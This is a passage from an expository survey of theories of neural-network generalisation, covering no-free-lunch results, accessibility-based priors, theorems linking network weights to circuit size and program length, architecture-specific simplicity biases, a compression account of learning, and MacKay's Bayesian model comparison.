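Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept the no-free-lunch result that networks do no better than chance when averaged over all Boolean functions. For them the key question is "why is the data that we care about so simple?", which would remain open even if everyone agreed on a measure of complexity.

Past experience cannot show which functions will work on new inputs without a prior of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers modulo 19 to themselves. A creature survives a day if its function returns that day's number unchanged. Suppose the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, the survivors' answers to a new number on day four are still spread evenly, and only one in 19 survives. The survivors do better only if functions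 like f(x) = x were more common at the start, as they might be if simple molecular machinery computes them.

The objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* goes beyond no free lunch. A classical learner that chooses from a short list of functions also needs a list that suits the task. But its training error is guaranteed to be close to its test error without any assumption about the task, and a bad list can be detected because no function on it fits the training data. A network that can fit random labels can reach a perfect training score even when its inductive bias doesn't suit the task, so that score is informative only if we already assume that the bias does suit it.

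The paper considers three ways to justify that assumption and endorses none of them. One is to take the simplicity of the world as a basic principle, which the paper finds too strong and too general to explain much. Another is to argue that people make data simple when they collect, sort and label it. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text gathered from the internet. The third is to look for structure in each field separately. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that real photographs have particular statistical patterns, including power laws, that deep networks are good at exploiting. Such claims are easier to test but don't provide a general principle.

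Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning how briefly something can be described for someone who can use all the information they already have. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole play with the words "Text of Hamlet". A lookup table of next year's sports results is inaccessible to everyone, even if some language gives it a short name. They prove that an ideal predictor based on accessibility does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to ignore languages designed to make an overfit function look simple. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and the theorem does not show that neural networks resemble it.

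### Theorems about the smallest networks

Two recent theorems connect networks to standard measures of complexity. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, uses circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit. His theorem is about ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

A circuit can only approximate a function with continuous outputs, so Jacot asks how fast the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the size grows as ε^−γ with γ above 2, halving the error requires more than four times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because halving the error of an average estimated from random samples takes four times as many samples.

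For the network, Jacot defines a complexity R, a sum of the sizes of the weights in which each weight counts according to how strongly it can affect the output. A network with a small R is easy to prune. One can remove all but about R²/ε² of its connections without changing its output by more than ε, and what remains translates into a circuit of about that size. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem has two directions for any ω above 1:

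- If ResNets can approximate a function to within ε with R growing as ε^(1−ω), then circuits of size ε^(−2ω) can too.
- If circuits of size ε^(−ω) can approximate a function, then ResNets can do so with R growing as ε^(1−ω).

The second direction also requires the function to have no sudden jumps, and it uses a stricter measure of error and a measure of circuit size that favours circuits with few layers. Because the exponents differ by a factor of two, translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size. Minimising R could therefore produce a circuit of about a million gates when the ideal one has 1,000.

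Musat relates weights to program length instead, for transformers that apply one layer repeatedly, have unlimited memory and store each weight with fixed precision. If N(f) is the smallest total weight size that can compute f, measured in units of the smallest non-zero weight, then

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. The logarithm appears because a network can store information in the positions of its non-zero weights. Specifying the positions of k weights in a table with about k rows and k columns takes roughly k log2 k bits, far more than their values if each value has only a few options.

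Both theorems concern the smallest weights that can compute a function, not weights drawn at random or found by SGD. Musat proves that minimising the training loss plus a penalty on weight size would compress the data almost as well as the best program-based description, if the penalty has the right strength and the task is complex enough. This applies to the global minimum, and nobody has shown that training reaches it. Jacot lists proving that gradient descent converges as a future goal. In addition, Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without any explicit penalty on their weights.

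The smallest weight size, N(f), also does not directly give a prior. Musat notes that if probability fell by a constant factor with each unit of N(f), the probabilities would add up to infinity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, but N(f) grows only as K/log2 K, so the number of complex functions eventually outweighs any such penalty. This is the same problem as in premise 4. Parity on seven bits is a finite example of a function that is small but improbable, since about two dozen gates can compute it but random networks very rarely do.

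### Architectures and amounts of data

A fixed measure of complexity also reveals differences between networks. *Neural Redshift*, by Damien Teney and colleagues, found that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, they argued in a 2025 follow-up that the preference for simple functions comes from standard ReLU units. They considered ReLU networks near-optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

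If "simple" meant only "probable", every architecture would favour simple functions by definition, and these differences would disappear. The findings are therefore evidence against both the circularity objection and any claim that neural networks prefer simplicity as such. Engineers choose an activation function partly because it works on their data, so some of the match between prior and target may come from that choice.

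The preferred function can also change with the amount of data, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, showed. They treat learning as sending a set of labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule, at a cost of L bits, and then corrects its predictions, at an average cost of d bits per label. For N examples the total is

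L + N × d.

Suppose a crude rule has L = 100 and d = 0.5, while a better one has L = 2,000 and d = 0.1. The crude rule gives the shorter message below 4,750 examples, and the better rule does above that. With very few examples, listing the labels can give a shorter message than either rule. Marty and colleagues therefore warn that a preference for short descriptions can encourage memorisation when data are scarce.

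To test the account, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from some added noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. In some experiments a watermark along the edge of the image was a very good clue, but using it meant learning many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and switched to shape when it was larger. When there were watermarks, networks switched again, from shape to watermarks, as the data grew further, which made them less reliable on images without the usual watermarks. Across set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

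This is strong evidence that the trade-off predicts what trained networks do, but it does less to answer the circularity objection. Marty and colleagues estimated L from how many examples the same kind of network needed to learn each clue on its own. "Simple" therefore means "learnable by this kind of network from few examples", and one set of training runs is used to predict another. The prediction could have failed, but its success does not show that networks prefer what is simple by an independent measure. A network that relies on colour is also not overfit in the usual sense, since it does well on new images from the same source and fails only when the source changes.

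### MacKay's razor compares models

Another "Occam's razor" in the literature on neural networks is easy to confuse with the prior over functions. In the early 1990s, David MacKay applied to neural networks the existing Bayesian idea of comparing models by their evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the data before its parameters are fitted. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it can assign only a little to each.

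*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares two models of a falling ball. In one, the ball's height is a quadratic function of time, and the other adds a cubic term. After four measurements that fit both models, the evidence favours the quadratic by a factor of about 120. Most of this comes from the third measurement. The first two determine the quadratic's two parameters fairly well, so its prediction for the third is sharp, while the cubic's is still broad. The penalty on the cubic model depends on the prior for its extra term. If the experimenter expected that term to be tiny, the evidence hardly distinguishes between the models.

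When the labels are noiseless, the evidence for a network is P(S), the probability that it fits the training set with random weights. An unbiased network gives every possible labelling the same probability, while a network biased towards simple functions gives more to simple labellings and less to most others. By MacKay's razor, the biased network would therefore be the better model if the labels follow a simple rule, and the unbiased one usually would be if they are random.

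The argument about overfitting compares functions within one network instead. P(S) is the same for all of them, so MacKay's razor gives no reason to prefer the target to an overfit function that also fits S. The razor does not necessarily favour simple functions either. Suppose a model could compute only two functions, each a string of 128 coin tosses, with equal probability. If one of them happened to fit S, the model's evidence would be at least one half, far higher than any ordinary network's. The razor also does not penalise extra weights as such. Widening a network lowers its evidence only if it lowers P(S), and in Peleg and Hein's experiments P(S) did not change with width.
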